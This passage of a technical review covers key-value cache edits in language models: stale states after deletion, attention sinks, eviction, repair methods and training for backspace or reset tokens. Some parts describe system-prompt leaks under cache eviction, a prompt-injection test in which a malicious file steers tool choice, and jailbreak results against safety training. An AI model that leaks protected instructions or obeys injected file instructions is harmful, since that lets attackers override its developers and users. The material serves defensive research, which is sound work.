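In the addition example, the wrong subtotal of 70 can influence a later token directly, through line 3's cache entries, or indirectly, through the word "that" in line 4. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the 70 supplied 40% of the information in the cached states of "that", and that a new token gives 20% of its attention to the 70, 50% to "that" and 30% to other tokens. The 70 then contributes 0.2 directly and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 indirectly. Deleting only line 3's entries removes the direct part. But attention weights always add up to 1, so the weight on "that" grows from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and the indirect part grows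 to 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. The 70's total contribution therefore falls only from 0.4 to 0.25. Contributions in a real model don't add up this neatly, because the model transforms the vectors between layers and information can pass through several later tokens in turn.

*When to Evict, Not What to Keep* (2026) splits the output of attention into a part from the entries that stay and a part from the entries that go:

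O = (1 − β) · O_keep + β · V_evict

Here β is the share of attention that falls on the removed entries, V_evict is the weighted average of their values, and O_keep is the weighted average of the remaining values. After the removal, the output is O_keep. The formula describes the direct route exactly, but the values in O_keep may still depend on the deleted text. Only recomputing or replacing those values closes this indirect route.

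### A changed order status

In *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, Li measured how much each route matters. Each prompt contained a rule, such as "cancel an order only if its status is pending", and a field with the order's status. When the status changes from pending to shipped, the model should refuse to cancel the order. In a similar version, the field held a customer's account role, and the prompt also included thirty irrelevant rules, a list of tools and a short conversation. That prompt had about 958 tokens, two of which were the changed value.

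Li compared four states of the cache by their recovery, which is the share of the full change in the model's decision that each state produces. A recovery of 0 means the decision is still based on the old value, and 1 means it is the same as if the new value had been there from the start.

| Cache state | States of the field | States of the later text | Recovery on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
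| Stale | Old | Old | 0, by definition |
| Field only | New | Old | −0.028 |
| Everything from the field onward | New | Recomputed | 1.0 |
| Fresh run on the new prompt | New | New | 1, by definition |

The recovery of 1.0 is expected, because causal attention makes the third state the same as a fresh run. The result just below zero is more important, because the model acted on the old value even though it could attend directly to the new one. Refreshing only the field also had almost no effect on Gemma-2-9B (0.005) and a small effect on Mistral-7B (0.137).

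Li's explanation is that the model works out the consequence of the field while it reads the prompt and stores that conclusion in the states of later tokens, especially punctuation, line breaks and other tokens that mark boundaries. To find where the conclusion was stored, Li transferred the states of individual later positions from one version of the prompt to the other. The eight positions with the largest effects together recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, while eight random positions recovered at most 0.035. Positions chosen for their large effects should do better than random ones, but only eight were needed to recover most of the decision.

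On a simpler task, eight random positions recovered 0.48 on Gemma-2-9B and 0.53 on Mistral-7B, compared with about 0.95 for the selected positions. The information was spread more widely over the later text in those cases.

### A stored conclusion or a copy of the field

The later states might simply contain copies of the old value, which the model looks up when deciding. To test this, Li kept the field identical and changed one token in the rule. For example, the field might always give the role as "verified_admin", while the rule forbids refunds to one named role. The model should pass the request to a human if the rule names "verified_admin" and issue the refund if it names "suspended_user".

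Moving the later text's states from one of these prompts to the other transferred the whole change in the decision (recoveries of 0.998 to 1.009). Moving only the changed token's states had no effect (−0.007 to 0.007). A copy of the field can't explain this, since the field was the same in both prompts.

The result could still reflect a copy of the word that was changed in the rule. Li's evidence against this comes from simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors. They could detect the conclusion at a later token about a third of the way through the layers, while the decision settled about three quarters of the way through. This evidence is weaker than the transfers because a classifier can find information that the model doesn't use.

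Li also planted a false conclusion by leaving the field and the text before it unchanged and taking the states of the later text from a prompt with the opposite answer. The models' answers followed the planted states almost completely, with recoveries of 0.98 to 1.02, although the field was still available to them and supported the original answer. Leftover states can therefore influence the answer more than the visible text does.

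The paper says that the field's own keys and values account for less than 1% of the decision, but some of its results don't fit that figure. When the question was close to a direct lookup of the field's value, refreshing the field alone recovered 0.25 to 0.63. It recovered 0.55 on Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, in an experiment where the field was part of a stored user profile. The conclusion matters most when the model has to derive something from the field.

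### Reasoning again, or adding a correction

Refreshing only the field worked much better when the model wrote out its reasoning before deciding. On Qwen3-8B, recovery was 1.00 with reasoning and 0.00 without it. The new reasoning tokens can attend to the refreshed field, so their states hold an up-to-date conclusion that the model can use in its final decision. In tests on stored user profiles, the same edit led to the correct decision 92% of the time on Qwen3-1.7B, 99% on Qwen3-4B and 98% on Qwen3-32B.

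Reasoning may only move the extra computation from rereading the prompt to writing more tokens. In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the field-only edit, compared with 249 when it read the new prompt from the start. The remedy also depends on the new value being in the context. If software deletes a line without replacing it, which Li didn't test, the model has no new value to find when it reasons and may rely on the leftover states.

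The erratum, a line such as "account_role has just changed to suspended_user", works without a reasoning trace. It leaves all the stale states in place and adds a recent statement that overrides them. In eight test tasks, Qwen3-8B gave the correct action a probability of 1.00 after an erratum, which took 12% of the computation needed to process the whole prompt again. Putting the changing field at the end of the prompt from the start took only 5.2%, but developers must know in advance which fields will change.

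Stronger wording didn't help. A bare statement of the new value, a labelled update and an explicit override all gave the safe action a probability of about 1.0, but telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered that probability to 0.81. Li also changed a field back and forth over 28 turns, adding an erratum each time. The model's decisions agreed with those from full recomputation 79 to 99% of the time, with no steady decline over the turns.

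Errata save the most time on busy servers. Li simulated many requests that shared a policy of about 8,000 tokens. When the policy itself was edited to include the new value, the slowest 10% of requests waited at least 22 to 55 seconds for their first token, depending on the load. With an erratum, that wait was between 86 milliseconds and one second. But an erratum leaves the old text in the context, so it cannot remove private data.

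*Models Take Notes at Prefill* has a single author, and most of its prompts are synthetic, though some tests use a retail policy from a public benchmark. Several of the main tests used only 12 to 18 cases. All the edits changed text the model had read rather than text it had written. Attention works the same way on both, so a model's own deleted lines probably leave similar traces in the cache, but this is an inference. A model also tends to write out its conclusions, and recomputing the cache leaves those words in place.

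### Why the first few tokens matter

The most damaging tokens to remove from the cache may carry almost no meaning. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in the cache. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between at each step.

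| Tokens kept in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| Four line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Without its first tokens, the model could barely predict the text. Four line breaks in their place worked almost as well as the original words, so the model can't have been relying on the meaning of those tokens. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, and the weights in each head must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant. During training, the model tends to learn to put the spare weight on the first tokens, because every later token can attend to them.

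The formula for removed entries shows why losing a sink is so disruptive. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in which the first token received 83% of the attention in one layer. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the layer's attention output is about 0.17 · O_keep. Removing the token raises the output to O_keep, nearly six times as large, although no useful information has been lost.

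*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that some sinks add the same update to many tokens, so removing such a sink also removes information. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many heads that attend mainly to a sink contribute little, even though removing the token that marks the beginning of the text can badly degrade a model.

The damage varied between models. With 2,048 tokens in the cache, dropping the first ones raised Falcon-7B's perplexity from 12.1 to 17.9 and MPT-7B's from 15.0 to 460. The cached states caused the problem rather than the shortened text, since the model performed well when Xiao and colleagues recomputed the states from the most recent tokens alone. But recomputing was much slower. Their method, StreamingLLM, instead keeps the first four tokens' entries and a moving window of recent ones. Deleting part of a model's answer would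 not normally remove the sinks, because they are at the start of the prompt.

Newer architectures give the spare attention somewhere else to go. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models add a learned number to the denominator in each head, which, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), allows a head to attend to no tokens. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) gives the formula, where xᵢ is the score of token i and z is the learned number:

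aᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / ( exp(z) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ) )

If exp(z) is 27 and three tokens each have exp(xⱼ) = 1, each token gets a weight of 1/30, and the three weights add up to only 10%. The number z is part of the model, so no edit to the cache can delete it. Qiu and colleagues instead multiply each head's output by a gate, a value between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. This cut the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%.

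Park, Choi and Lee (2026), in *ValueDiff*, counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention. The share was 86 to 90% in Llama 3 models and close to zero in GPT-OSS-20B and in Qwen3.5, which uses gates. But *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) still found first-token sinks in the middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B, perhaps because it measured them differently. Letting heads leave some attention unassigned may also not be enough by itself to make the first tokens safe to delete. Xiao and colleagues trained a small model this way, with a fixed 1 in the softmax denominator, and its perplexity still rose to 29,214 when they dropped the first tokens.

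Evidence on very long contexts is also missing. Kimi K3, which has a context of one million tokens, combines gates with layers that keep a fixed-size state. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, point out that published measurements of gated attention stop at 128,000 tokens. Their own test models had only about a million parameters and didn't reproduce the benefit of gating, so their results don't show how Kimi K3 behaves.

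### Uneven damage from cache eviction

To save memory, serving software may remove cache entries that it predicts the model won't need, a practice called eviction. Eviction is meant to leave the model's behavior unchanged, whereas deleting an error is meant to change it. Information from evicted tokens that survives in the remaining entries is therefore useful, as it can be when an agent discards finished work. Most eviction experiments remove parts of the prompt rather than the model's own output, but they still show what happens when entries are removed and the rest aren't recomputed.

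Removing most of a model's cache can lower its average score only slightly. In *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a component to select which entries of Qwen3-8B's cache to keep. With 75% of the cache removed, the model scored 90.14 on RULER, a test of long contexts, which was 3.72 points below its score with the full cache. On LongBench, a set of tasks with real documents, its score fell by 1.36 points.

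Such averages can hide severe local losses. *When to Evict, Not What to Keep* measured β for SnapKV, a common method that keeps the entries that the most recent tokens attend to. With 128 tokens kept per head, the missing entries would have received 16.7% of later attention on average. The median was 9.4%, but in the worst tenth of cases the share was at least 43%. *Coverage-Driven KV Cache Eviction for Efficient and Improved Inference of LLM* (2026) found that SnapKV mostly keeps the end of the prompt. In one multiple-choice example, the correct option came first and received very little attention.

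The best rule for choosing entries also depends on the model. Park and colleagues tested prompts of about 8,000 tokens with room for 2,048 in the cache. The table shows the percentage of its full-cache accuracy on RULER that each model retained.

| Model | StreamingLLM | SnapKV | KeyNorm | KeyDiff | ValueDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 40.1 | 75.5 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.9 | 18.7 | 23.1 | 31.9 | 21.8 |
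| Gemma3-4B | 40.6 | 66.2 | 11.9 | 81.7 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9 | 77.2 | 24.2 | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3 | 80.2 | 64.1 | 88.9 | 91.3 |

KeyNorm ranks entries by the length of their key vectors. It was the best of these methods on Llama 3.1-8B but left Gemma3-4B with only 11.9% of its accuracy. ValueDiff, the researchers' own method, keeps the entries whose values differ most from the average. It did well on most of the newer models, but every method failed badly on Qwen2.5-7B. This test is harder than most because the software evicted entries after every 128 tokens of the prompt, and later tokens couldn't attend to the evicted entries.

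Park and colleagues also evicted entries while models wrote out solutions to mathematics problems, so the lost entries included the model's own reasoning. With the cache limited to 25% of its full size, choosing which entries to keep with ValueDiff instead of earlier methods raised scores by up to about 20 points on models with gated attention.

Eviction can also affect some instructions much more than others. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five eviction methods on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They gave each model a system prompt (text from the developer that precedes the conversation) in which one part told the model not to reveal its instructions and the other told it how to answer. They then evicted some of the prompt's cache entries and asked the model either to do a task or to reveal its instructions.

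When the secrecy instruction came first, the models still followed the instruction about how to answer well under heavy compression, but they soon began to reveal it. Methods such as StreamingLLM and SnapKV had removed far more of the secrecy instruction's cache entries than of the other instruction's. At very high compression the leaks became less complete, because the models had lost too much of the text to repeat it. Reversing the order of the two instructions made the models worse at following the one about how to answer.

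These failures may differ from Li's finding that conclusions survive in later states because of when the request appeared. Li's prompts contained both the rule and the request before the edit, so the model could work out the answer in advance. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the request came after the eviction, when the model needed the instruction itself. A deleted passage may therefore still influence conclusions the model has already drawn but be unavailable for new questions.

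Chen and colleagues reduced the leaks by protecting important words or by evicting similar shares of each instruction. Most later methods also protect the first few and most recent positions, according to *BellowsKV* (2026). In *IndexMem*, Yang, Gu and colleagues (2026) kept the first four tokens in every method they compared. They argue that eviction does less harm in tasks that depend on finding a single fact than in tasks such as summarizing, where the useful information is spread over many tokens that each seem unimportant.

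## Repairing the cache after an edit

Recomputing the suffix is the only repair that replaces every stale state. Each token of the suffix s attends to the whole prefix p, to the suffix tokens before it and to itself. For a suffix of L = |s| tokens, the number of token pairs in each layer and attention head is therefore:

L|p| + L(L + 1)/2

Suppose an agent deletes a 200-token tool result that has 2,000 tokens before it and 30,000 after it. The first term is 60 million and the second is about 450 million, so the exact repair requires about 510 million pairs. Rebuilding only the 200 positions of the edited span would require about 420,000. The length of the deleted passage doesn't affect the number of pairs in the exact repair.

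Counting only pairs exaggerates the difference, because a transformer also does a fixed amount of work on every token. *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts this work at 48.7 billion arithmetic operations per token for Qwen3.6-27B, plus about 393,000 for each pair. At these rates, the exact repair, recomputing the suffix in the example, takes about 1,660 trillion operations, and rebuilding the edited span takes about 10 trillion. The exact repair therefore takes about 170 times as many operations, rather than the 1,200 times obtained by counting only pairs.

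An agent that frequently edits its context has to repeat this recomputation many times. In another calculation by Shao and colleagues, the model reads a 20,000-token prompt and writes 500 tokens. If only the last 2,000 prompt tokens are new, the turn takes about a quarter of the computation needed after an edit halfway through the prompt.

### Correcting positions only

The approximate repair that takes the least computation deletes the cache entries of the edited span and rotates the later keys to their new positions. Positional Integrity Encoding, which He and colleagues published in 2025, does this for code. When a programmer changes the middle of a file that the model has already processed, the software keeps the cached states of the unchanged code and corrects their positions. The context shift in llama.cpp, a program for running models on personal computers, works the same way when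 the context is full. It drops a block of older tokens, which can include part of the model's own output, and moves the later entries to earlier positions.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PatchKV*, measured how much staleness remains after the correction. They compared the old cached vectors with those from a fresh run on the edited text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Across three models, the corrected keys scored 0.90 to 0.94 just after the edit and more than 0.99 at the far end of the suffix. The values scored only 0.68 to 0.75 near the edit and 0.97 to 0.99 at the far end. Most of the remaining staleness is therefore in the text shortly after the edit.

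In Leyline, the cache-editing system of Ma and colleagues, the position-correcting mode is called AMORTIZE and the recomputing mode is called FORGET. Each edit instruction gives the start and end of the span, the replacement text and the mode. AMORTIZE is meant only to match what the model would have written with the old text still in its context and the later positions renumbered, which may differ from what it would write from the edited text alone.

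On prompts of about 17,000 tokens, AMORTIZE raised the share of tokens taken from the cache by 11.2 percentage points compared with ordinary prefix caching, and saved up to 241 milliseconds per request. In a separate test, a simple rule that cut old tool results from an agent's history raised the share of debugging tasks solved by 14.3 percentage points. Ma and colleagues attribute that gain to the shorter context, so recomputation would presumably have produced it too, but more slowly. Leyline currently works only with multi-head latent attention, a design that keeps position information in a separate part of each key.

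### Recomputing part of the suffix

Selective recomputation began with a related problem. A service may process retrieved documents separately, store their caches and later join them in one prompt, so each document's cached states contain no information about the documents before it. CacheBlend, which Yao and colleagues published in 2025, adds the missing information by recomputing about 15% of the tokens, choosing those whose cached states deviate most from the correct ones. Li and colleagues point out that a repair after a deletion has to do the opposite and remove information that no longer applies.

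PatchKV applies selective recomputation to edits. Yang and colleagues designed it for agents that wait for a tool while the serving software moves their cache to the computer's main memory. If someone replaces a passage in the middle of the context during the wait, PatchKV recomputes the stretch of the suffix directly after the edit and a small number of distant suffix blocks that received the most attention before the edit. A formula fitted to earlier examples predicts the length of the stretch from the lengths of the prefix, the new text and the suffix. PatchKV restores all other blocks from memory with corrected positions, some of them at lower numerical precision.

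The distant blocks matter even though their states have changed little. Yang and colleagues recomputed the stretch after the edit, along with an equal number of further blocks chosen in different ways. They measured how often the model's continuation was identical to the one after an exact repair. Adding the high-attention blocks raised this rate from 81% to 95% on Qwen3-32B, from 86% to 97% on GLM-4-9B and from 87% to 97% on Llama-3.3-70B. Adding random blocks, low-attention blocks or more blocks near the edit gave no consistent gain.

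On three sets of questions about long documents, PatchKV produced the first token of the answer 2.5 to 3.9 times as fast as full recomputation of the suffix, and 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast as CacheBlend. Its answers scored at least as high as CacheBlend's in six of nine model-task combinations, and at most 1.36 points lower in the others. Part of the speed comes from moving data at lower precision, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of recomputing fewer tokens.

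Yu and colleagues fixed the number of tokens to recompute and asked which ones to choose. Their method, Semantic-Unit Refresh, works as follows:

1. It compares the embedding of each suffix token (the vector that represents the token before the first layer) with the embeddings of the words in the next question.
2. It divides the suffix into units such as sentences and paragraphs, and ranks each unit by the average of its four best token scores.
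3. It recomputes whole units in order of rank until it has used up the budget, taking only part of the last one if necessary.

In the main test, which Li and colleagues devised, two sentences hidden in a long text give different "magic numbers" for the same key. The software deletes the earlier sentence after the model has read the whole text, and the model should then give only the later number. Yu and colleagues ran 96 such cases, with contexts of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, on five models. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers. The methods in the three middle columns all use the same token scores and recompute 2% of the suffix.

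| Model | Positions corrected only | Isolated tokens | One continuous stretch | Semantic-Unit Refresh | Whole suffix recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | 7.3 | 75.0 | 89.6 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 13.5 | 89.6 | 84.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 7.3 | 65.6 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 11.5 | 43.8 | 89.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 68.8 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 97.9 | 97.9 |

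Recomputing whole units beat recomputing isolated tokens by more than 80 points on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, but by only 6 points on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The location also mattered, since randomly chosen units gave 2.1% on both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B.

Isolated tokens did far better when Yu and colleagues chose them by the attention they received from the question, reaching 77.1% on Qwen3-8B and 85.4% on Llama-3.3-70B, again with 2% of the suffix. The weakness may come more from the low-compute embedding score than from the isolation. The score selects words that resemble the question, such as "magic number", but misses the digits of the answer, which recomputing the whole sentence would include.

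Yu and colleagues also tried CacheBlend's rule of recomputing the tokens that deviate most. On Qwen3-8B, no answers were correct when they recomputed 2% of the suffix, and 53.1% were correct when they recomputed 40%. They tested only this selection rule, inside their own system, so this doesn't show how well the full CacheBlend system would perform. The result is consistent with the argument that a deletion needs a different kind of repair.

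The savings in time are much smaller than the savings in tokens. On questions about ordinary documents, Yu and colleagues recomputed 5% of the suffix and measured the time from the edit to the end of the answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B took 2.04 seconds, compared with 2.16 seconds when they recomputed the whole suffix, and Llama-3.3-70B took 0.54 seconds instead of 0.64. Choosing the tokens, copying the cache and writing the answer all take time, no matter how few tokens the model recomputes. The gain should be larger with longer suffixes.

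This kind of partial recomputation can let some of the old information return, because a recomputed token still attends to earlier tokens whose states are stale. Semantic-Unit Refresh also chooses which tokens to recompute based on the next question, so a different question may require another repair.

### Training a replacement for the deleted entries

KVEraser, Li and colleagues' method, leaves all the suffix's stale cache entries in place and tries to counteract their effect by overwriting the edited span's entries with an equal number of new keys and values, so no later token changes position. An adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to the model, computes the new entries from the cache of the prefix and the deleted text. The adapter has about 0.6% as many trainable parameters as the model.

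During training, the model first reads the clean text p ⊕ s and a question u, and writes an answer a₁, …, a_N. The adapter then learns to make the same answer likely when the model works from the patched cache:

Loss(φ) = − Σₜ log P(aₜ | patched cache, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here φ stands for the adapter's parameters, and the model's own parameters stay fixed. The loss depends only on the answer, so the patched cache needn't resemble the one that recomputation would produce. Li and colleagues first trained the adapter on 80,000 long Wikipedia texts, inserting into each a short passage retrieved for its similarity to the text. They then trained it on examples of its intended tasks.

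On the magic-number test, Qwen3-8B was almost always right at every length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, with either KVEraser or full recomputation. Over that range, the time KVEraser needed after the deletion grew by 29.6%, while the time for full recomputation grew by a factor of 17.6. But the training data included this kind of test.

KVEraser was less accurate on unfamiliar kinds of material. It answered 85 to 91% of questions correctly on three sets of questions about documents, and scored 86% on a tool-selection test in which a malicious file contained instructions to choose the wrong tool. Full recomputation was more accurate, but took 2.9 to 4.4 times as long on the document questions and 10.7 times as long on the tool-selection test. In a separate test, KVEraser's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 77.8% when the deleted passage grew from 100 tokens, the longest in the training data, to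 1,000. Li and colleagues didn't test deleting more than one passage from the same context.

PatchKV, Semantic-Unit Refresh and KVEraser were all tested on edits to text that the model had read, so the results don't show how well they work on edits to text that the model has written.

### When stale states do no visible harm

Position correction alone failed almost completely in some of these tests. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered only 0 to 3% of the magic-number test correctly with this method. But two papers from autumn 2026 report good results from reusing stale suffixes in agents that edit their own histories, which contain both tool results and the model's own output.

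In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B for document research, machine learning and programming tasks. Reusing the suffix after each edit reduced prompt-processing work by 4 to 15% per request, with no measurable change in accuracy. Shao and colleagues gave the same model 830 research questions that required searching a collection of documents. Suffix reuse matched the accuracy of ordinary serving with 65% of the computation.

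The relevance of the deleted text is the best-supported explanation for the conflict, because Yu and colleagues varied it while keeping the models and the repair the same. In their document tests, they inserted a passage that didn't support the answer and then deleted it. With position correction alone, Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 41.7% of these questions correctly and Llama-3.3-70B 54.7%, only 1.7 and 2.3 points lower than when the models reprocessed the whole edited text. On the magic-number test, where the deleted sentence directly answers the question, the same two models scored 13.5% and 1.0%.

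Li and colleagues' document tests gave intermediate results. They included only questions that the model answered correctly without an inserted passage and wrongly with it. After position correction, Llama-3.1-8B answered 63 to 79% of these questions correctly, so stale states made it miss the other 21 to 37%.

Agents often delete material that is harmless in this sense, such as a search that found nothing. They may also replace a long passage with a summary. If the summary repeats a finding that the stale states contain, those states support the visible text. Shao and colleagues suggest that the extra information can even help.

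The scoring of the magic-number test makes the failure look more complete than it is. Li and colleagues found that after position correction the model often gave the right number along with numbers that were in neither sentence, which counts as a wrong answer. The model had computed the remaining sentence's states when both sentences were present, which may be why it listed more than one number.

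Written reasoning may also protect agents. Li and colleagues told their models to reply only with digits or a short answer, while Shao and colleagues' agent wrote reasoning traces. *Models Take Notes at Prefill* found that reasoning restored correct decisions after a field changed, but in that case the model could read the new value in its context. Neither agent paper compared runs with and without reasoning, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

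The agent experiments by Shao and colleagues were also a mild test of stale states, because reuse beyond the unchanged prefix covered only 7.8% of all prompt tokens. The automatic removal of old reasoning traces accounted for 5.3 percentage points, and the agent's own edits for 2.5. This reuse could still save a third of the computation because ordinary prefix caching already covered much of the rest of the prompt.

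The model's architecture also made the test easier. Qwen3.6-27B uses linear attention in 48 of its 64 layers. Shao and colleagues carry the running state of these layers across the edit unchanged, so it keeps information from the deleted text. The edit directly changes only the other 16 layers. Good accuracy in this system therefore doesn't show how well a model with ordinary attention in every layer would perform.

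Finally, a loss like the 1.7 to 2.3 points that Yu and colleagues found could easily have gone unnoticed. One of the benchmarks that Devoto and colleagues describe has 90 questions. If a model answers about half of them correctly, chance gives its score a standard error of about 5 points. With 830 questions, the standard error is still about 1.7 points. The results support reusing stale states after an agent discards irrelevant or finished material, but not when the deleted text was wrong or malicious and bears on what the model does next.

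### What counts as a successful repair

Most of these experiments count a repair as successful if the model gives the right answer. Li and colleagues state the somewhat stricter aim that a model using the patched cache should give likely answers nearly the same probabilities as it does with the clean text. A repair can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

In one experiment, Yu and colleagues moved the evidence for an answer from before the deleted passage to after it, where its cached states would be stale. The benefit of recomputing the suffix rose by 6.0 percentage points in accuracy, but did not change significantly when measured by the probability of the reference answer. Whether a repair method appears necessary could therefore depend on the measure used.

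Requiring a repaired cache to produce identical output would be too strict. Software can repair a cache exactly by recomputing the suffix or by reprocessing the whole edited text. The two methods are mathematically equivalent but round numbers differently. Yu and colleagues found that their answers differed in 2.3% to 10.7% of comparisons, depending on the model. When they repeated the second method, its answers differed at most 1.7% of the time. An approximate repair that changes a few percent of answers may therefore be no worse than switching between the two exact methods.

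KVEraser removes harmful text far more reliably than position correction alone, but its remaining failures are a serious problem that a good average score can hide. In the tool-selection test, KVEraser failed on 14 of 100 cases, and the model chose the attacker's tool in all 14. Position correction alone failed on 72, and the model chose the attacker's tool in about three quarters of those.

For private data, even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't be enough. Yu and colleagues warn that a correct answer doesn't prove erasure, because a repaired cache may retain deleted information in the states that weren't recomputed. A later question could draw on those states. Full recomputation, as in Leyline's FORGET mode, takes the longest but avoids this risk, since the cache then contains nothing about the deleted passage except what the remaining text reveals.

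## Training a model to erase its errors or to write past them

Instead of repairing the cache, which leaves the model unchanged, a developer can address text mismatch by training the model on texts that contain mistakes and corrections, so that it learns to continue after a mistake. Some methods train the model to delete the mistake, while others train it to leave the mistake in place and write the correction after it. Both require example mistakes for training, which may not resemble the ones the model makes.

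### A backspace action

*SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) treats text generation as a series of decisions. At each step, given the text so far, the model either adds a token or deletes the last one. Cundy and Ermon added this backspace action because some wrong tokens have no good continuation. If a stray Japanese character appears in the middle of an English sentence, no further tokens will turn the sentence back into ordinary English.

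A backspace removes text from the end, so it causes neither mismatch. During training, a mask stops later tokens from attending to deleted ones. Cundy and Ermon show that appending tokens and deleting them from the end are the only actions that never require the model to recompute earlier states.

They also changed what the training minimizes, because teacher forcing puts little constraint on what the model does after an unusual token. SequenceMatch compares how often the model and the data reach each text and take each action from it, a quantity called the occupancy:

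ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p(a | s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

Here p(a | s) is the probability of the action, P(sₜ = s) is the probability that the text is s after t actions, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Training then reduces a χ² (chi-squared) divergence between the data's occupancy and an equal mixture of the data's and the model's:

D = Σ m · (ρ_data / m − 1)², where m = (ρ_data + ρ_model) / 2

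The sum covers every pair of text and action. D is 0 if the two occupancies are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 2% of the model's occupancy falls on texts that never occur in the data. For those texts, ρ_data is 0 and m sums to 0.01, so they add 0.01 to the divergence. In ordinary training, they raise the loss only indirectly, because that 2% is missing from the real continuations.

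Computing this loss requires samples of the model's own generated text, which the software stores and reuses. With texts of 1,024 tokens, a training step took more than five times as long as an ordinary one.

Human texts contain no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon added them to the training data. At a small share of positions, they inserted a random token, followed it with a backspace, and then continued the original text. The loss does not treat the random token as an example to imitate, so the model learns to delete such tokens without learning to write them.

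The SequenceMatch paper fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on web text and had it continue 256-token passages for another 256 tokens. It scored the results with MAUVE, which measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones, with 1 as the maximum. SequenceMatch scored 0.91 and ordinary training 0.85, with error margins of 0.02 to 0.03. Ordinary training with the backspace examples added scored 0.84, so the gain came from the new loss, or from the loss and the backspace together. Perplexity on human text rose slightly, from 6.99 with ordinary training to 7.13 with SequenceMatch, as expected, because ordinary training directly minimizes perplexity.

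A second experiment tested whether the inserted errors need to be realistic. The model learned to add and subtract in different number bases from only 5,000 examples. In some versions the errors were random tokens from the whole vocabulary, and in others they were wrong digits that were valid in the base, which are much closer to real slips. The wrong digits improved accuracy both with the SequenceMatch loss and with ordinary training on the same backspace examples. The random tokens didn't help ordinary training and helped SequenceMatch only somewhat. Cundy and Ermon think the random tokens mainly teach the model what a backspace does. With SequenceMatch, the model can then learn when to use it from samples of its own writing, which contain its real errors.

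A plausible error is also harder to catch. Cundy and Ermon replaced the last token of several web passages with a random one and published the model's continuations. The model usually deleted the random token immediately. But when a passage about an election ended with "A recount is not automatic, operations", the model kept "operations" and continued with "manager Michael McLaughlin said", inventing a person to fit the word.

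Because the deleted token leaves no trace, the model returns to the state it was in before the mistake. Suppose it writes a wrong token with probability 0.3 and a right one with probability 0.7, and deletes the wrong one 90% of the time. After each deletion the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7 again, so the wrong token remains in 0.03 / 0.73, or about 4%, of the texts. With greedy decoding, if the wrong token is the model's first choice and the model deletes it, the model will keep writing and deleting the same token forever.

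### A reset token for unsafe answers

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to abandon a whole answer and start again. If a model has begun to help with a harmful request, it can write a special reset token, and the service then returns only the text after that token. The rejected opening stays in the model's context, unlike text removed by a backspace, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this can help the model write a safer answer.

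Training had two stages. In the first, the model was given a harmful request and the opening of an unsafe answer, and learned to continue with the reset token and a safe answer. A safety classifier selected openings that were already recognizably unsafe. The loss left out the tokens of the unsafe opening, so this stage didn't make them more likely. The second stage used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The model learned to prefer an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe answer over the complete unsafe answer. It also learned to prefer a safe answer over one that starts safely, resets and becomes unsafe.

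Llama-3-8B used the reset token on only 0.2% of the safety prompts after the first stage of training, but on 49.9% after both stages. The table compares models trained in both stages with models trained on the same data but without the reset token. The first four rows give the percentage of unsafe answers.

| Test | Llama-3-8B, no reset | Llama-3-8B, reset | Gemma-2-2B, no reset | Gemma-2-2B, reset |
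|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, greedy decoding | 5.2 | 1.5 | 10.8 | 6.1 |
| Harmful requests, random sampling | 14.4 | 2.8 | 25.2 | 7.6 |
| Harmful requests with inserted assistant text | 85.0 | 2.6 | 50.4 | 11.6 |
| Harmful requests rewritten by an attack program (AutoDAN) | 84.0 | 37.0 | 82.0 | 60.0 |
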